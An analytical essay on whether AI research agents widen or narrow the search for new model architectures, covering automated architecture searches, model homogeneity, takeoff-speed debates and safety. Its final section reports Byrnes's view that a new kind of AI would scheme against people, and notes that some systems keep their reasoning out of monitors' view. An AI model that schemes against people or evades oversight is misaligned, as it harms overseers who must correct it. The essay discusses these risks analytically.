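Jerry Tworek of Core Automation argued in an August 2026 interview that AI-assisted research can widen the search. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, 许 reports Tworek's view that nobody has replaced the transformer because the code for a new architecture was hard to write, and a researcher whose small test worked still had to win chips and staff for a bigger one. Tworek thinks agents remove much of the coding difficulty, so his company is returning to designs that others abandoned. If an experiment took a day instead of a month, he says, research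 would go 30 times as fast.

The 30-fold speedup is a hope expressed by someone whose company depends on it. Achieving it would also require every part of an experiment to get faster. Suppose a variation on the transformer takes 2 days to program, an unusual design takes 20, and each takes 10 days to train. If agents cut programming time by 95%, the unusual design takes 11 days in total instead of 30, which is only 2.7 times as fast.

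Even that smaller gain could change what labs try. The unusual design used to take two and a half times as long as the familiar one, and now it takes only 9% longer. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the extra cost of unusual projects pushes firms toward similar ones, so a lab that saves mostly on unusual projects has more reason to choose them.

People outside the labs can already get some of this saving. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a 630-line program by Andrej Karpathy that runs the whole cycle of experiments on a single graphics chip. But Tworek himself says agents are much better at following clear instructions than at having ideas. He finds their insights poor, and the more varied ones usually no better, so people at his company still choose the research directions.

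### A machine that designs architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, another system in which language models come up with the ideas. It looks for better versions of DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that uses the delta rule.

In each round, an agent takes one of the ten best designs so far and modifies it. The agent also sees four other good designs and a few relevant notes from a library that summarizes about 100 research papers. It writes a rationale and the code together. The system rejects proposals that nearly repeat earlier ones or contain obvious errors, then trains a small model and scores it:

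fitness = ⅓ × [σ(reduction in error) + σ(gain on tests) + judge's rating]

The function σ maps each improvement to a value between 0 and 1, so that one very large improvement can't dominate the score. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as novelty and simplicity. Another agent then analyzes the result and saves its conclusions for later rounds.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
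|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

The whole project used about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. The designs it found still beat DeltaNet when scaled up, but the gains were small. Across 14 tests, the five finalists averaged 0.56 percentage points higher than DeltaNet. The best gained 0.97 points and the weakest 0.07, compared with 0.34 for the human-designed Mamba-2. The finalists also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time, which might have erased some of their lead.

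ASI-Arch's rules make it unlikely to find a radically better design. It discards any model whose error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means the model has access to the answers. The precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size. The first stage would also reject any design that helps only large models.

The winning designs were also fairly conventional, mostly recombining known parts such as gates and convolutions. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design's ideas came from. Among the 105 designs that passed verification, 48.6% of the ideas came from the library of human research and 44.8% from earlier experiments. The system invented the other 6.6%, compared with 10.4% of the ideas in designs that did not pass. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same search and extends the method to training data and training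 algorithms, which would let agents change more of the common recipe.

### A team of agents with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to make their research agents more varied by giving each of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra a profile from a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept private notes. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose recent ideas had worked, but reserved some for agents that had been used less.

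In 80 rounds, the team trained and scored 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each. The best design adds a small second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer relative of DeltaNet. The small memory stores information useful to every query, and the main memory then learns only what the small one missed. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design still beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, scoring 54.5% against 52.7% on common-sense questions. However, its lead at finding details hidden in a text shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 0.4.

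The profiles seemed to help. The team was still improving its designs in round 68 when it had them, but found its best design in round 22 when it didn't. Its best design scored 1.04 on the search's combined measure with the profiles, compared with 0.54 without them.

Luck could explain some of this difference, since the comparison seems to rest on one search of each kind. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one task from the same starting point, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each run tended to settle on one group of ideas and keep refining it. A lab could therefore widen its search by restarting the agent several times.

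Both architecture searches stayed within linear attention, and Liu and colleagues also fixed the model's depth, width and other layers. The systems therefore explored implementations of an existing approach, and neither search shows that agents can find a new one.

### Narrower science with AI

The largest study of AI's effect on scientists suggests that AI may help individual researchers without helping their field. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

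To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a point p in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then calculated how far the most distant paper in a sample lay from the sample's center c:

range = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers, and were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers gathered around popular results but built less on one another's work.

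This comparison doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and papers that share a method may naturally cover fewer topics than papers that don't. AI papers would narrow science if they drew researchers away from topics with little data, but not if they were additional to other research. The study can't establish cause, mostly covers tools older than chatbots, and leaves out computer science, where topic diversity began falling before AI writing tools were common.

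*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined grant proposals and awards at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2021 to 2025. The data included 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The researchers estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract and measured how much the abstract differed from projects the same agency had funded the year before.

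The study compared each scientist's abstracts with one another. Abstracts with high AI use (the 75th percentile) were less distinctive than those with low use (the 25th percentile), by about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. At NIH, high use was also associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more publications, but not with more highly cited ones. At NSF, it was associated with neither benefit.

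Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had made only the writing more uniform, and not the ideas, by having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The measured distinctiveness hardly changed. But scientists may use AI most when they write their more routine proposals, in which case AI wouldn't be what makes those proposals routine. The submissions also came from just two universities. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers may favor safe projects that promise several publications, and that AI helps proposals fit that pattern.

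### Do different models have the same ideas?

If every lab's agents produce similar ideas, separate labs could end up running much the same search. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the average similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

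Those averages exaggerate the similarity, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored about 0.7. This overlap doesn't explain all of the similarity, though. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in the original study scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same prompts would vary, and people also often compare time to a river.

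Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the answer most models would give, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Metaphors are weak evidence about architecture research, but agents also tend to converge when they propose experiments. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five agent systems. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 7.5% smaller than between human papers. The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models that wasn't small, so greater ability may not solve the problem. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tried to teach a model new tasks without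 making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined small add-on sets of weights with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most.

Giving agents different starting points may not be enough to keep their searches different. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested teams of five agents that looked for defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In some teams, each agent began with a different human idea, but these teams soon settled on one family of methods and did no better than teams without human ideas. Liu and colleagues' agents kept their different profiles and private notes throughout the search, which may be why variety helped them more.

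Agents can still add ideas that people would miss. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds that they often choose the same problems as human researchers but propose different solutions. A narrow search also sometimes works better. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six agents on 18 machine learning tasks, focused exploration was associated with better results, but a wider variety of solutions was not. Each task starts from an established method, though, so the benchmark mainly rewards improving what already exists.

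### More small tests, but few large ones

The argument that AI widens the search is that it lowers the cost of each test, while most of the evidence that AI narrows the search concerns which ideas people and agents choose. Both effects can occur together. Suppose a lab runs 100 small tests a year, ten of them on unusual architectures. Agents let it run 1,000, but they choose familiar ideas more often, so only 30 are on unusual architectures. The lab now runs three times as many tests of unusual architectures, although their share has fallen from 10% to 3%.

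If the lab has enough computing power for four large confirming runs a year, and every design has the same chance of being chosen, the expected number of those runs that test an unusual design falls from 0.4 to 0.12. The lab would be searching more widely in small models but more narrowly in large ones. It could prevent this narrowing by reserving one large run for an unusual design, which it could then choose from 30 candidates instead of ten.

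Automated searches have not come close to that kind of confirmation. Each of ASI-Arch's final tests took about 1.2×10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, and would cost roughly $260 at the prices used earlier. A $22 million run, still well below frontier scale, would take about 85,000 times as many operations. Agents can write the code for such a run but can't greatly reduce the cost of the chips it needs.

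### What a lab could measure

The most useful measurement would compare how a lab divides computing among approaches in its large runs before and after it adopts agents. The lab could convert the shares into an equivalent number of approaches that receive equal computing, as with paper topics, and do the same for its small runs. The figures below are invented.

| Runs | Transformers | Each of two other approaches | Equivalent number of approaches |
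|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before agents | 90% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Small, with agents | 70% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Large, before agents | 96% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Large, with agents | 98% | 1% | 1.1 |

If agents added variety to a lab's small experiments but not to its large runs, a lab that counted only the small experiments would conclude that agents had widened its search, even though the extra variety had not reached the models that matter most. The lab would have to define what counts as a separate approach before counting, because it could otherwise raise the number just by relabeling hybrids. It should also record whether a person or an agent proposed each design, since a change in budget or management could alter each approach's share of the experiments.

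Labs' computing records probably contain most of this information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) already recommends that companies track how they distribute their computing, though by type of work rather than by approach. It also suggests that governments could collect such figures confidentially and combine them across the industry. Combined figures by approach could show outsiders whether the search was widening without revealing any one lab's plans.

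## Whether a neglected approach would arrive as a sudden jump

If frontier labs rarely test unusual designs at full scale, a much better one could go unnoticed for years and then improve very quickly once somebody took it up. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. An approach exists that is much better than the one the labs share.
2. Few people are looking for it.
3. Small experiments don't reveal its promise.
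4. Huge computing resources are ready for whoever finds it.

If all four hold, AI could make several years' worth of normal progress within months, and most of the industry would have no warning.

### Byrnes and the simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, makes the fullest case for a jump, though he disagrees with two of these premises. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He expects a different kind of AI to reach superintelligence with a fairly simple learning algorithm like the brain's.

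His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all learn in roughly the same way. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome. People have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, although they did not evolve to do any of these. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it is simple or would run efficiently on computer chips.

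Byrnes thinks the new approach would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go, and any missing part could keep it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it worked, it would need little more to surpass people. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take researchers 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two calendar years.

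He rejects the idea that few people are looking, since researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm. He also guesses that training the new approach would take less than a thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 needed, and that researchers might use ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6,700.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but points to Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as inventions that could have come years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026 with AI's help, which fits his view that an important problem can go unsolved for a long time even when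 a solution is within reach. Byrnes also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools and won't discover the next approach themselves. That prediction is less certain now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A commenter on the essay argues that a weaker version of the approach would come first. Developers could make an early, inefficient version useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. The commenter expects that someone with a large cluster would build a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

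The commenter also doubts that a system would pass quickly from human to superhuman ability. The commenter estimates that a tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations of human Go players' skill. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. If that rate held throughout, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much compute.

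### Yudkowsky and Christiano

This disagreement predates the current boom. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a superintelligent AI would already transform the economy, so the change would be fast but visible, and companies would invest heavily in the technology before it reached its most powerful form.

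Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this with Christiano in September 2021. He agreed that weaker versions would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. One of his examples was a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. A reactor that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, but 22 billion if each is 1.001 times as large. The two reactors are almost identical, and an AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold. Yudkowsky also noted that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence, yet humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way there.

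Christiano replied that an AI able to improve itself explosively within two hours would follow one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but they disagreed about whether the slower AI would arrive more than two years before the faster one. If it didn't, the faster one would overtake it before it had time to change the world.

Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, a rating based on wins and losses. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012, an improvement that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. It took about five, so DeepMind was roughly a decade ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed this to earlier neglect, because individuals and small teams had written most Go programs before a large company took up the problem. He expected no such jump in general-purpose AI, because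 companies would already be spending enormous sums on every relevant technology.

Herding matters to the debate because it bears on that last assumption. An industry can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and still leave one approach as neglected as Go was in 2012. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the first airplane and the first nuclear reactor, which came from projects outside the mainstream of much larger fields. Christiano's argument works well for improvements to transformers, where several labs compete for every gain, but less well for ideas that none of them tests at scale.

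Coding assistants have since provided a partial test. Christiano guessed in 2021 that OpenAI's Codex would start at less than $10 million a year in value and then roughly double every year. As he expected, coding tools improved through many releases, with rivals close behind. But they became valuable much faster than he guessed, and even gradual improvement can be too fast for many people to prepare for. Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by late 2025.

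### How many years a jump is worth

Effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing, offers a way to measure a jump. If it normally grows by a factor g each year, a method that suddenly makes training k times as efficient is worth

J = log k / log g

years of normal progress. With g = 10, a hundredfold gain is worth 2 years.

Ten is a reasonable value for g. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and research on language models put the yearly gain in efficiency at roughly threefold. Multiplying the two gives a g of 12 to 15. More recent spending on single runs suggests slower growth. The cost of the most expensive run rose about tenfold between 2023 and July 2026, or roughly twofold a year. If a dollar also buys a third more computing each year and efficiency still triples, g is about 8. A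 hundredfold gain equals 2.2 years of growth at that rate and 1.7 years if g is 15, so the choice of g within this range makes little difference.

Labs need time to adopt a new method because they have to write fast code for it, find good settings and complete a training run that may last more than three months. If a gain worth J years of normal progress arrives evenly over T years, on top of normal progress, the field moves at 1 + J/T times its usual speed during those years. The table uses g = 10.

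| Efficiency gain | Years of normal progress | Speed if adoption takes 3 months | Speed if it takes 1 year | Speed if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 5 times normal | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 100-fold | 2 | 9 times normal | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 13 times normal | 4 times | 1.75 times |

Outsiders might have trouble telling a hundredfold gain over four years from a good period of ordinary research, but the same gain over three months would shock the industry.

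The size of the jump also depends on who makes the discovery. A startup with a fiftieth of a leading lab's computing power would need a 50-fold gain to catch up. A hundredfold gain would put it ahead by a factor of two, a lead of less than four months of progress. Rivals took about that long to publish a recipe for a model like OpenAI's o1. If the leading lab found the same method itself, it would gain the full two years and keep that advantage until others copied the method.

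The formula assumes that the old approach could eventually reach the same ability with more computing power. If Byrnes is right that language models never will, no finite k describes the difference and the calculation doesn't apply. The formula also doesn't measure how much a year of progress changes the world. Two years of progress could bring somewhat better assistants, or take AI to the point where it no longer needs human researchers.

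### The transformer's own arrival

The transformer is the best recent example of a new approach displacing an old one. Its inventors first tested it on translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The table shows English-to-German scores for single models.

| Model | Developer | Date | BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
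| GNMT, recurrent | Google | September 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3×10^19 |
| Recurrent mixture of experts | Google | January 2017 | 26.0 | 2.0×10^19 |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | Facebook | May 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6×10^18 |
| Transformer, base | Google | June 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, large | Google | June 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 |

The smaller transformer beat the previous best single model using about a sixth as much computing. At g = 10, a sixfold saving corresponds to around nine months. The larger transformer scored 2.4 points higher than the previous best, which had risen by 1.4 points over the nine months before. At that pace, a 2.4-point gain would have taken about fifteen months. Both figures are rough, but they suggest a jump of about a year on this task.

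The transformer fits the argument for a hidden breakthrough poorly. Small experiments revealed its promise, since it was clearly better in tests that took eight chips a few days or less. As Christiano would expect, it had weaker predecessors in the recurrent translation models that had used attention since 2014. It also came from one of the richest companies in the field.

The transformer's advantage grew as labs built larger models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it reached 352-fold over older recurrent models at typical 2023 budgets. That would be worth about 2.5 years of progress at g = 10, but labs gained it over roughly six years, which would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast as usual. In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated the transformer's advantage in language modeling at only about threefold. A change can therefore be much larger than experts recognize at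 the time and still arrive gradually, because the computing power needed to benefit from it doesn't exist yet.

Much of that computing now exists. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and says that most of that time went into scaling up. A lab that found a new approach now could give it enormous computing power immediately. The history mostly supports him. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about 14,000 times as much computing as the large translation model of 2017. But ChatGPT came another two and a half years later, and developers spent much of that time teaching models to follow instructions. A new approach might need a similar period of work, which more chips wouldn't shorten.

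The transformer benefited both an incumbent and a newcomer. Google used it in its search engine from 2019, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organization, used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. OpenAI could do this because Google had published the design, though OpenAI also needed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019 to pay for larger models. A lab that made a comparable discovery today would probably keep it secret for as long as it could, so the next change could surprise rivals more than the transformer did.

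### What herding adds to the argument

Herding can leave a better approach undiscovered, but it is not evidence that one exists. The evidence offered is the brain and the general record of technologies replacing one another. Rival designs have so far produced large savings on particular tasks, but not the broad leap in ability that the argument for a sudden jump requires.

Herding gives the most support to the claim that few people are looking, but mainly for approaches that need large experiments, since many academics already try unusual ideas on small models. This makes it hard to combine herding with Byrnes's version. If a few thousand dollars of computing is enough, a university could make the discovery, and the big labs' shared preference for transformers would matter much less. If the approach needs a frontier-scale run, herding could well delay it, but its discoverers would first have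 to persuade somebody to pay for that run, which would give at least some people advance notice.

It is also hard for an approach to be both hidden in small tests and vastly better in large ones. Suppose a design is exactly as efficient as a transformer at 10^21 operations and 100 times as efficient at 10^27, and its advantage grows steadily in between:

k(C) = (C / 10^21)^(1/3)

In a $22 run of 10^19 operations, the design would look bad because it would need 4.6 times as much computing as a transformer. But it would be 4.6 times as efficient as a transformer at 10^23 operations, where a run costs about $220,000, and more than 20 times as efficient at 10^25, where a run costs $22 million. The field would miss this advantage only if every lab and startup rejected the design after the cheapest tests. Shared habits make that possible, but one stubborn team with a few hundred thousand dollars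 could find the advantage.

Byrnes avoids this difficulty by assuming that the approach doesn't work until all its essential parts are in place. There would then be no smooth curve to extrapolate, and a partial version could fail at every size. This is the most plausible way for a very large advantage to stay hidden. It is also the hardest to test in advance, because researchers can't easily tell an approach that lacks one crucial part from one that will never work.

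The labs' race to scale up transformers has built data centers that a new approach could use. Alexander thinks labs won't risk new approaches while scaling keeps working. If it stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had, and then progress at about the old rate. A longer stall could produce a jump. If transformers stopped improving for two years while the labs' computing grew threefold a year, a new approach would start with nine times the computing available when the stall began. At g = 10, that equals nearly an extra year of progress. Existing chips might suit the new approach badly, though, and labs would probably buy fewer if their models stopped improving.

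The timing is very uncertain. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something *a* years old has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. But if the reasoning models of 2024 count as equally important, the chance reaches 25% in about eight months. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the next approach would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive.

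### What a different system would mean for safety

A post on the LessWrong forum in April 2025 called it lucky that the labs build AI in much the same way. They use the same basic design, similar data and the same training objective, and they sell similar chatbots, so safety researchers have to understand only one kind of system. The post also argued that different designs would give the world more chances to build something catastrophic. Its author therefore worried more about Google DeepMind, whose research seemed less like everyone else's, than about labs that were ahead of it.

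Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If four labs share one design, they also share its flaws, so the chance of disaster is 10%. If they use four unrelated designs and a flaw in any of them would be catastrophic, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. But if the world could recover as long as one sound system remained, perhaps by using it to detect or contain the others, disaster would require all four designs to fail. The chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, compared with 10% for a shared design.

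Variety is therefore safer if working systems can make up for broken ones, but similarity is safer if a single failure can't be undone. Working systems can make up for most of today's failures, such as the mistakes one lab's model misses when checking another's because both models make them. The post is about much more powerful systems, for which a single failure might be irreversible.

After a sudden change of approach, the old systems would still share their flaws, and safety methods designed for them might not work on the new one. Developers now look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that language models write out, but a system like Pathway's BDH-CQ never writes its reasoning down. Developers would also have to rebuild their tools for interpreting a transformer's internal activity. Limits on what a system can access would carry over more easily, but tests of its abilities might not.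 Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning could fail a test and later work out how to do the task.

Regulation would have similar problems. Governments can keep track of a few companies with giant data centers, but if Byrnes is right about how much computing power the new kind of system needs, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once they knew how. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that unless researchers made a conceptual breakthrough first, such a system would scheme against people and not be even slightly nice. He therefore sees the search for a successor to language models as part of the danger, and complains that researchers who pursue it often present their work as making AI more controllable or robust.

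On this view, a wider search would make the industry less dependent on transformers but could also bring a dangerous system sooner. Byrnes wants safety researchers to prepare while the new approach still looks irrelevant, since he expects little time between its first impressive results and superintelligence. They could start by testing their methods on small versions of unusual designs, which would cost far less than a frontier training run and show which methods work only on transformers.
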